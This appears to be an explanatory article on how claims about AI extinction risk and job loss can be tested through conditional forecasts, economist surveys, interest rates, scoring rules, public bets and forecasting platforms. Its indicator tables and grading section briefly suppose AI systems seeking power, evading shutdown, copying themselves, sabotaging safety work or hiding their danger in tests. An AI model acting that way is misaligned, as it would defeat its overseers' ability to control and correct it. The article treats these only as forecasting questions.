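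1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of U, then suggested events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that estimate a lot.
2. A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.
3. Eight superforecasters gave snap judgements on all 75, at about a minute each. The researchers used these, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views, to decide which questions deserved more time.
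4. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the chosen questions, giving P(C) and P(U|C). Eleven worried experts each answered a few of them. In the end, 13 of the 75 questions got this longer treatment.
5. The researchers scored every question and compared the 13 with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

The score is based on value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer:

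VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It equals the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster can expect from using the new probability q instead of the old one p, if q is right. An event that would change her mind completely still has a low value of information if she is almost sure it won't happen.

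For Alice, D is 0.0184 after a yes and 0.0061 after a no. The average of the two, weighted by 35% and 65%, is 0.0104, which is the value of her question. The most any question could be worth to her is 0.50, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen (the entropy of U). Her question is therefore worth 2.1% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues report scores as percentages of the maximum so that they can compare people who start from very different estimates. The superforecasters' average estimate of U was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%.

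| Indicator | By | Superforecasters' score | Worried experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world's response hasn't reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling or getting online | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
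| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think a pathogen that could wipe out humanity is possible and will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, experts find alignment very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and, by the available tests, aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
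| AI passes a demanding Turing test (popular question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

*Scores are averages, as percentages of the maximum value of information.*

By the superforecasters' scores, the new questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones. The Manifold question with the most traders, about AI making films, scored 0.00%. But the new questions for 2030 still weren't very informative, averaging only about 1.2% of the maximum score. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because most people who write questions for forecasting sites want to know about an event for its own sake.

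A single person can also account for most of a score. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of their money or their vote by 2030, but said this would multiply the risk of extinction by 100, from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum. Without that answer, the average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5% across the remaining seven people, and the ninefold advantage shrinks to roughly sixfold. The top score in the table also depends heavily on one strong opinion.

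The question about developers disabling an AI that seeks power is a safer choice. It held up best when the researchers repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers, and the experts also found it informative. But it may be hard to resolve. For example, people could argue for a long time about whether OpenAI was trying to disable an AI when it shut down its training service in July 2026.

Nearer indicators also tend to be less informative. The experts' scores averaged 0.63% for events by 2030 and 5.9% for events between 2040 and 2070, one of the study's few statistically significant differences. The indicators most informative to worried people may arrive too late to help anyone decide what to do.

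Several indicators together can shift a forecast more than one can. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four indicators: the million deaths, the loss of access to money and voting, the cheap pathogens and the AI that seeks power. Their average estimate of U was 0.94% by then. It would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four happened and rise to about 10% if all of them did, which is still lower than the experts' initial estimate.

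That average of 0.94% was almost four times the 0.25% from the main survey, mostly because two people had raised their estimates about fourfold since then. With so few forecasters, the questions' ranking could easily change in a bigger study. The colleagues who stood in for the worried experts were also poor guides. One question that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list came second among the experts' indicators for 2030.

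A more basic limit is that these scores measure what people *expect* would change their minds. Hardly anyone has tested whether conditional forecasts are accurate, and the forecasters' initial answers often broke the identity by rating C and U together as more likely than U itself. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again after 2030 to see whether their views have changed as much as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast U and four of the indicators in a series that closes in July 2100.

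### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues had people who disagreed search for indicators together. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on what evidence should change each side's views. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

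The outcome being forecast, U, was now an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument may have changed the estimates even less than those figures suggest, because three of the six worried participants who lowered theirs cited politicians and the public starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

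The two sides didn't simply misunderstand each other, since both could set out their opponents' best arguments. Nor did they disagree about everything.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
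| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| When AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both camps therefore accepted something close to the first step of the extinction argument, that AI will surpass people. They disagreed about how soon it would run the world, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well people would respond. Many sceptics were uneasy about the subject too, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

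The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible indicators. The one that would do most to bring the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate its effect with two participants whose estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the group finds those abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become more worried while the sceptic's estimate would hardly change. If it doesn't, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. When the two results are weighted by their probabilities, the expected gap is only about one point smaller than the original.

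Other popular subjects of debate were worse tests. The median member of each camp would not change their estimate of the risk if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if Washington required companies to test AI before release, or if AI risk became a partisan issue. The median worried participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem seems to meet that condition. But by the participants' own answers, this should leave the worried group's estimate of the risk at about 20% and the sceptics' at about 0.12%.

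The sceptics and the worried group would each learn most from people on their own side changing their minds. The sceptics' best indicator was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 will put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more. The worried group's best indicator was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will halve their estimates, which wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate at all. Trusting people whose judgement you respect is reasonable, but somebody in each group still has to find evidence that isn't another person's opinion.

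Participants couldn't always agree on which way an event should move their estimates. A disaster can be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also frighten governments into making AI safer. One question asked about two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When the worried group spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of catastrophe if the incidents happened rose to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version, it fell to 17%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study similarly asked why the study's experts thought a "warning shot" would make extinction more likely. The institute replied that few experts had answered, and that they may have expected this kind of incident, in which AI shuts people out of voting or banking, to provoke less of a response than deaths would.

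For the same reason, these answers are a poor guide to policy. A forecaster may think that strict AI laws reduce the risk and still become more worried on hearing that the United States has passed them, because only an alarming AI would have persuaded Congress to act.

The worried participants gave more weight to long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposite view. Another agreed, but replied that if a complicated argument can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough. However, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did in the earlier Persuasion Tournament, which weakens this objection.

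### If AI progress is rapid, what happens to jobs?

Conditional forecasts about jobs will be easier to check. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three versions of 2030 and asked respondents which one the world would most resemble.

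On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. In the moderate scenario, AI can run research laboratories with some supervision and do coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every software engineer and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people.

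Under the rapid version, the median economist predicted that labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The economists attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They predicted that the economy would grow by 3.5% a year, a rate that the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s.

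The median economist also expected unemployment of about 6% in the rapid version, well below the 10–20% in Amodei's warning. But if these economists are right, much of AI's effect won't show up in the unemployment rate, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

Without knowing how fast AI would progress, the economists expected participation to fall to 58% by 2050; assuming rapid progress, they expected 55%. If medians combined in the way averages do, the identity would imply a forecast of about 58.5% without rapid progress. Learning whether progress had been rapid would therefore change the forecast little, lowering it by three points if it had and raising it by about half a point if it hadn't. By contrast, the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 after rapid progress spanned 15.5 points, from 45.5% to 61%.

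Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about when it will arrive. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights that only 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios. The other 95% includes each expert's uncertainty about her own answer as well as disagreement between experts. For economic growth in 2030, that uncertainty accounts for nearly 80% of the total variance. The conclusion is better supported for participation in 2050, where about half of the variance comes from experts who expect different results from the same scenario, and only about 4% from the difference between scenarios.

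Another problem with the 2050 forecasts is that the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the following 20 years. Two economists who agree that progress will be rapid until 2030 may still expect very different AI capabilities in 2050, and the calculation counts that as a disagreement about economics.

The forecasts for 2030 will be tested first, and only those for the scenario closest to reality will count. That scenario may be hard to choose if, for example, AI writes software as well as the rapid scenario describes while robots still struggle to wash dishes. But the result should help to settle whether extremely capable AI leads to mass job loss, which better AI benchmarks can't do. If AI becomes extremely capable and participation barely moves, people who predict mass job loss won't be able to say they were wrong only about the technology.

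Instead of asking experts, researchers can build a model that spells out the steps from AI to unemployment. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, assume that AI automates a growing share of mental work and that the people it displaces must look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. Such a model can still be wrong, but critics can challenge specific assumptions, such as how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

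### What interest rates should already show

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that requires no waiting. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person. If they expected AI to kill everyone, they would also have less reason to save, because they wouldn't live to spend the money. With less saving and more borrowing, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise in both cases. A standard textbook formula, extended to cover extinction, puts this as:

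r ≈ ρ + θg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate should be about 3%. If growth rose to 10%, the rate should rise to about 11%. When the three economists wrote, long-term US government bonds paid less than 2% after inflation. They concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction in the next few decades.

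The argument is much better at ruling out extreme expectations than moderate ones. A 90% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 23 points to the interest rate, which would be easy to detect. Hubinger's 10% would add about one point, or perhaps a tenth of a point if only a tenth of investors agreed with him. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, which Halperin co-wrote, expected growth to be about one point higher if progress is rapid. Since they gave rapid progress a 14% chance, their forecast should raise rates by only about 0.15 points.

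Long-term interest rates would rise whether investors expected an AI boom or a catastrophe, so high rates wouldn't distinguish the two. Government borrowing and fear of inflation also raise these rates, so a rise might have nothing to do with AI.

Low rates are also ambiguous, because AI could make people save *more*. Someone who fears losing her job to AI has a reason to build up savings now, and to buy shares if she thinks the profits will go to whoever owns the machines. Enough people like her could hold rates down even if most investors expected enormous growth. The formula assumes everyone will share equally in that growth, which many people doubt.

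It isn't clear that well-informed investors could correct a mistaken market either. A trader who is sure of extinction in 2035 can bet on rising rates, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her early enough for her to spend the money. She could instead borrow heavily and spend now, as Yudkowsky could with Caplan's $100, but lenders limit how much one person can borrow. Markets can also only reflect what investors believe. In early 2023 most investors had probably not thought hard about superintelligence, so their lack of alarm was only weak evidence against the risk.

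### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

For its more distant questions, the Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Forecasters predict the median answer of another panel, whose members are trying to predict the first panel's median. If both panels are skilled, have seen the same evidence and can't talk to each other, the easiest way for them to match is to work out the most reasonable estimate.

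The method fails when a forecaster thinks she knows better than the panel. Suppose she believes the risk is 5% but expects the panel's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the median, she expects a penalty of 0.0016 for reporting 5% and none for reporting 1%. The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration could describe the sceptics' views very well. If the organisers had paid them to predict the sceptics' median, they would have answered close to 0.1%, which would have shown only that they knew what the sceptics thought. Pairing them with other worried people would only reward them for agreeing with their own side.

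Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful for getting people who already share evidence and methods to work hard on a question, but it can't settle a dispute between people who don't share them. A simpler option is to pay everyone a fixed sum whatever their answers, as McCaslin and colleagues did. They asked the superforecasters for their own estimates and, separately, for their predictions of the experts' answers.

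Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" can reward forecasters who disagree with the majority. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others will share it, and people earn points if their opinion turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of AI researchers put extinction risk above 10%, but the researchers had predicted, on average, that 15% would. Each researcher in that 30% earns ln(30/15), or 0.69. Those who put the risk lower make up 70% instead of the predicted 85%, so they each lose 0.19.

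This scoring method rewards honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each person should therefore expect her real opinion to turn out more common than others predict. The method needs many respondents who don't coordinate their answers. It rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if a whole profession is wrong about AI, its members can all still earn points by answering honestly.

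Forecasters can also predict what a later panel will say, as in the third question about Amodei's warning. The sceptics' favourite indicator does this by asking whether the median superforecaster in 2030 will put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median worried participant 30%, so in a few years an ordinary Brier score will show which forecast was more accurate.

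## How would the claims people make be sorted?

Few readers can spend eight weeks on a claim about AI or consult a panel of superforecasters, but a procedure that takes a few minutes will sort most of the claims they hear.

1. Write down the speaker's exact words and the date.
2. Split them into statements that could be true or false separately.
3. Decide whether each statement is a description, a causal claim, a forecast or a value judgement.
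4. Add a deadline and a data source if the speaker gave none. If the words allow several readings, choose the one kindest to the speaker.
5. Find a base rate. If nothing like the event has happened before, look for an indicator instead.
6. Ask the speaker what would change their mind, or look for a place where they have already answered.
7. Grade the claim.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Testable now | The evidence exists, or someone could collect it |
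| Testable by a date | A known source will settle it by a known day |
| Testable only through indicators | Nothing will settle it in time to be useful, but nearer events should change its probability |
| Not testable as stated | No result would count against it until someone rewrites it |

The first step matters because claims change a lot when people repeat them. Hubinger gave AI a chance above 10% of killing everyone "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the deadline earlier, and so did *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which attacks the number as unscientific. Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" had probably become attached to Hubinger's figure. Fitting the same 10% into about four years more than doubles the risk per year.

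Amodei's warning has also become broader in retelling. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he claimed that AI will destroy half of *all* jobs within a couple of years. Professional forecasters also misstate claims. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, although his figure was for a catastrophic outcome, which people might survive.

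For example, in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year, misaligned AI will prevent "you from going about life normally". *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the full version, in which you might be dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage such as a war. The statement combines a forecast with a causal claim and has a deadline of November 2027, but it doesn't define "normally". A generous rule would count life as no longer normal if most Americans had to stay away from work or school for a month. That has happened about once in living memory, in 2020, so the base rate from all causes is perhaps 1% a year.

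Shlegeris's claim can be tested by a set date, and most of the outcomes on the list would leave people alive to check. Suppose an observer thinks Shlegeris's estimate of 20% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If life is still normal in November 2027, the observer's confidence in the 20% estimate should fall from 50% to 44%. Five safe years would reduce confidence in Hubinger's forecast by less than that.

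### The eight specimen claims, graded

| | Claim | Grade | Evidence to consult | Rewording that would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amodei: AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs, with unemployment at 10–20% | Testable by a date (May 2030) | The official unemployment rate; young people's share of office jobs | Replace "could" with a probability, and say how much of the rise AI must have caused |
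| 2 | Briggs: up to 9% of workers could be displaced | Not testable as stated | Productivity figures; government surveys of displaced workers | "If AI raises productivity by 15% by 2036, 6–9% of workers will have lost a job to it by then" |
| 3 | Huang: AI is creating an enormous number of jobs, not taking them | Testable now | Construction jobs linked to data centres; hiring in exposed occupations | "Since 2022, AI has added more American jobs than it has removed or prevented" |
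| 4 | Center for AI Safety: extinction risk should be a global priority | Not testable as stated | Forecasts of catastrophe from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | "AI is at least as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100" (testable through indicators) |
| 5 | Hubinger: above 10% within a decade | Testable only through indicators | Tests of whether AI sabotages safety work, evades shutdown or breaks into networks | "I give a 60% chance that evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030. If they don't, I will halve my estimate" |
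| 6 | Yudkowsky and Soares: if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone dies | Testable only through indicators | Whether each generation of models misbehaves less in tests its developers haven't seen | "By 2030, any AI that beats its developers at research will try to escape their control in tests" |
| 7 | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI is normal technology | Not testable as stated | Adoption by businesses; contests between AI and professional forecasters | "AI will not clearly beat teams of professional forecasters before 2028" |
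| 8 | Bird: OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe while it gives dangerous medical advice | Testable now | OpenAI's public statements; doctors' ratings of a random sample of chats | "At least one medical answer in 1,000 would endanger a patient who followed it" |

*The rewordings are illustrations. The speakers haven't agreed to them, and some might refuse.*

The grade for Amodei's claim is generous, because a claim that something "could" happen can never strictly be proved false. If unemployment stays at 4% until 2030, it may still be true that it could have risen. But he gave a range and a deadline and plainly meant them as a warning, so it seems fair to treat the claim as a forecast without a stated probability.

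Briggs also said "could" and "up to", so any result between zero and 9% fits. He gave no end date for the transition. Because only the sentence is graded, an economist who publishes his assumptions gets a lower grade than an executive talking to reporters, which feels wrong. Briggs could easily fix most of the problem by restoring the ten-year period from his June estimate.

Forecasts can help test the factual assumption behind the 2023 statement, that AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both from AI and from any cause. The median expert attributed roughly 30% of this century's total risk to AI if progress is slow and about two thirds if it is rapid. People can therefore think such a catastrophe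 is unlikely and still rank AI among its most likely causes. Whether reducing the risk from AI should be a priority also depends on how much anyone can reduce it and what else the money could buy.

The two slogans are the hardest claims to sort. "AI as Normal Technology" is compatible with almost any amount of change, since Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity as normal. Their essay is much better than its title because it makes predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares get the higher grade because they are more definite about the outcome, but their claim covers only "methods like today's". If somebody built a harmless superintelligence, they could say its makers must have used different methods. They could fix this by listing now which changes in method would count.

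Claims about jobs tend to be easier to test than claims about extinction, but testability varies within each group. The three job claims each have a different grade. Among the warnings about survival, Shlegeris's has a deadline next year, and parts of the others can be tested now. For example, Coxon wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and an anonymous survey of staff at the big laboratories could check that within a month. Claims about everyday harms vary too. Doctors could rate ChatGPT's medical advice this week, but nobody has a practical way to find out whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

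### Signs that a claim is avoiding a test

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story from a book by Carissa Véliz. Louis XI of France decided to execute his court astrologer, but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied, "I will die just three days before Your Majesty," and the king let him live. The prediction was precise, but only the king could test it, and he had a strong reason not to.

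Modern claims are usually hard to test because their wording is vague, and the most common sign is a missing date. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that after the September warnings the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader might take that to mean a 2% risk by 2029 and another a 40% risk by next summer, and Christiano could agree with either afterwards.

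A sceptic made the same mistake a few days later. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, dismissed the extinction warnings as "bullshit" and guessed that their real purpose was to prepare people for cuts in AI companies' capital spending, which were "on the horizon". The prediction gives no date for the cuts, so even three years of rising spending would not prove it wrong.

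Using "could" instead of a number has much the same effect. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes Coxon's post as saying that AI "could kill us all", which leaves readers to supply their own odds. Reporting exposure as loss is a different problem, because the original claim may be testable, but the test is then applied to the wrong claim. For example, headlines turned Goldman's 300 million exposed jobs into 300 million lost ones.

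Some speakers make a strong claim and retreat to a weaker one when challenged, which is easy when the outcome is loosely defined. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could possibly be *similarly* bad. Marks may have had permanent loss of control in mind. But if a reader takes such a phrase as a forecast of extinction and its author later points to the words in brackets, they are discussing different forecasts.

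The last sign is that the speaker counts every outcome as support. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products. Someone who agrees can explain a warning as hype, and silence as an effort to calm investors. On the other side, someone can treat a model's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. It helps to ask what the speaker would expect to see if they were wrong. For Marx's claim, a decent answer is that executives' private emails would show the same fear as their public statements. Courts and regulators can obtain such emails, so a reworded version of the claim would be testable now.

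None of these signs proves bad faith. People often leave out a date because they don't know it, and admitting that is better than inventing a year. You can learn more from how they respond when asked for a date or a number.

### The grade doesn't measure importance

An untestable claim can still be true and important. If a resident of Pompeii had said in AD 78 that Vesuvius would bury the town one day, nobody could have tested the claim except by waiting, because it gave no date or probability. Yet it would have been more important than any testable claim made in Pompeii that year, since Vesuvius buried the town in AD 79.

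In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) makes the case for taking such claims seriously by pointing out that if mathematicians' work reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for this work without being sure how worried to be. But nobody could measure a reduction of 0.1 points, so the institute could fail completely without anyone being able to tell. That is a reason to look hard for indicators of whether its work is useful, but it doesn't make the danger less real.

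A testable claim can also be correct but useless. Harford describes planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped them much, because they hadn't asked what kind of machine would do the computing, and much of it went to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a forecast of next month's unemployment rate can be clearly scored in a few weeks, but it is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace office workers.

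### Bets between named people

A public bet forces two people to agree on wording. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet on whether the American economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he used economic data because vague terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

deBoer set 17 conditions and would have to be right about all of them. zeshen, a user of the forum LessWrong, lists several. Unemployment must be no higher than 18% on 14 February 2029, and output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its level in February 2026. These are very loose definitions of normal. A 30% fall in output would be deeper than the Great Depression. If unemployment reached 15%, Amodei's forecast would have come true and deBoer could still win. This is a strong claim, that AI won't disrupt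 the economy, defended with a much weaker one. In fairness, each condition had to be loose because a single failure would lose him the bet.

The condition that no occupational category in the official statistics may lose half its jobs is too strict. The government's detailed survey covers 830 occupations. If each has only a one-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years for reasons unrelated to AI, the chance that at least one of them does is about 56%. zeshen took deBoer's side on every listed condition except this one.

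Alexander didn't take the bet, but people can still trade on its terms. In February, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance that all 17 conditions hold at 61% in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* A commenter on Manifold put the prices in a separate market on the individual conditions at 87% to 92%. If the conditions were independent, 17 of them at 90% would give a joint chance of 17%. Traders evidently expect them to hold or fail together, which makes sense because an upheaval that caused one to fail would probably cause several to fail.

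Other pairs have agreed on terms for a bet. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Vasco Grilo bets $2,000 that American unemployment will be below 8% in 2027. It was 4.0% in November 2026, so Grilo is well placed to win. Manheim's reasons for taking the other side included rapid AI progress, pessimism about economic policy, and the chance of a recession, so a win for Manheim wouldn't show whether AI had caused the unemployment.

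The August 2026 bet on economic growth between William MacAskill's side and Benjamin Moll's has the most careful rules. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, output per person in some quarter must be at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the parties will count only the humans. If the first estimate of growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. The parties settled most of these terms on X in two days. The one omission is that the rules don't require AI to have caused the growth, although it is hard to think of another explanation for 15%.

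Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects something drastic but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his bet with Caplan, which covers both possibilities. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet favours Karnofsky if the chance of either outcome is above about 17%. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of 7.2% a year. Caplan is the judge, which requires a lot of trust, and the bet is void if either man dies first. So, like Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, this one can't pay out on extinction, but unlike that bet it could pay out on a lesser disaster.

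The winner of a bet may not have made the better forecast. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives the probabilities of both bettors, Remmelt and Marcus. Remmelt is betting on a crash but expects to lose, putting the chance of winning at about a quarter. Marcus puts that chance at about 4%. If there is no crash, their Brier scores will be 0.06 and 0.002, both good, and the result will be little evidence of whose probability was closer to the truth.

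### What the forecasting platforms say

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts about American jobs. On 5 December 2026, its median forecast was that employment in 2030 would be 0.9% below its 2025 level, and in 2035 would be 2.2% below it. The government projects that employment will grow by about 3% over a decade. Metaculus' median forecast for unemployment among new graduates in 2030 was 9.5%.

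The spread around those medians is more relevant to Amodei's warning. Forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that employment in 2030 would be at least 6.2% below its 2025 level. If the labour force stayed at about 170 million, a fall of that size would mean unemployment of roughly 10%, the low end of the range he gave. The actual rate would probably be lower, because some people would stop looking for work.

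Metaculus asks forecasters about employment, not about AI, and acknowledges that it can't attribute the whole change to AI. To try to isolate AI's effect, it also asks what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The median forecast for 2035 is a fall of 2.2% on the first question and a rise of 0.7% on the second. The difference of about three percentage points is a rough measure of how much forecasters expect further AI progress to reduce employment, though some of them answered only one of the questions.

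The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts of catastrophe from AI models as well as people. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, takes the median of four leading models' forecasts.

| What AI would cause | By the end of | AI models, September 2026 | Experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
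| A single event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | not given | 62% |

*The wording of the 10% question differs slightly between the two groups.*

The models' estimates differ much less than people's do. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), a factor of five. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' and worried experts' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were more than a hundredfold apart. The bottom row is the most useful for testing. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. If no such event has happened by 2035, the experts will have some reason to worry less.

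Public forecasts of extinction itself are less consistent. In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers every cause, but 2% on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Unless AGI takes until the 2090s, extinction within five years of it would also be extinction before 2100, so the first number should be about as high as the second. Rounding may explain part of the gap, and far more people answered the older question.

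Resolution rules cause trouble even on easier questions. When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular, technology shares lost about $1 trillion. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of platform questions, asked whether that loss would count as an AI-caused disaster. The author replied that two of the questions didn't exclude it, though their writers surely hadn't meant to include it. The experts in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

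Platforms also differ on revised data. Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025) counts the first revision to the unemployment rate, while other questions use only the first published figure. Either rule works if forecasters know it in advance.

Getting a forecast on a reworded claim is becoming much cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that platforms cover few questions and play games with resolution criteria, and that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, so anyone could use one to forecast the new versions of Amodei's or Briggs's claims. The new version of Hubinger's claim needs a conditional forecast, which Alexander lists among the things AI forecasters have not yet proved they can do well.
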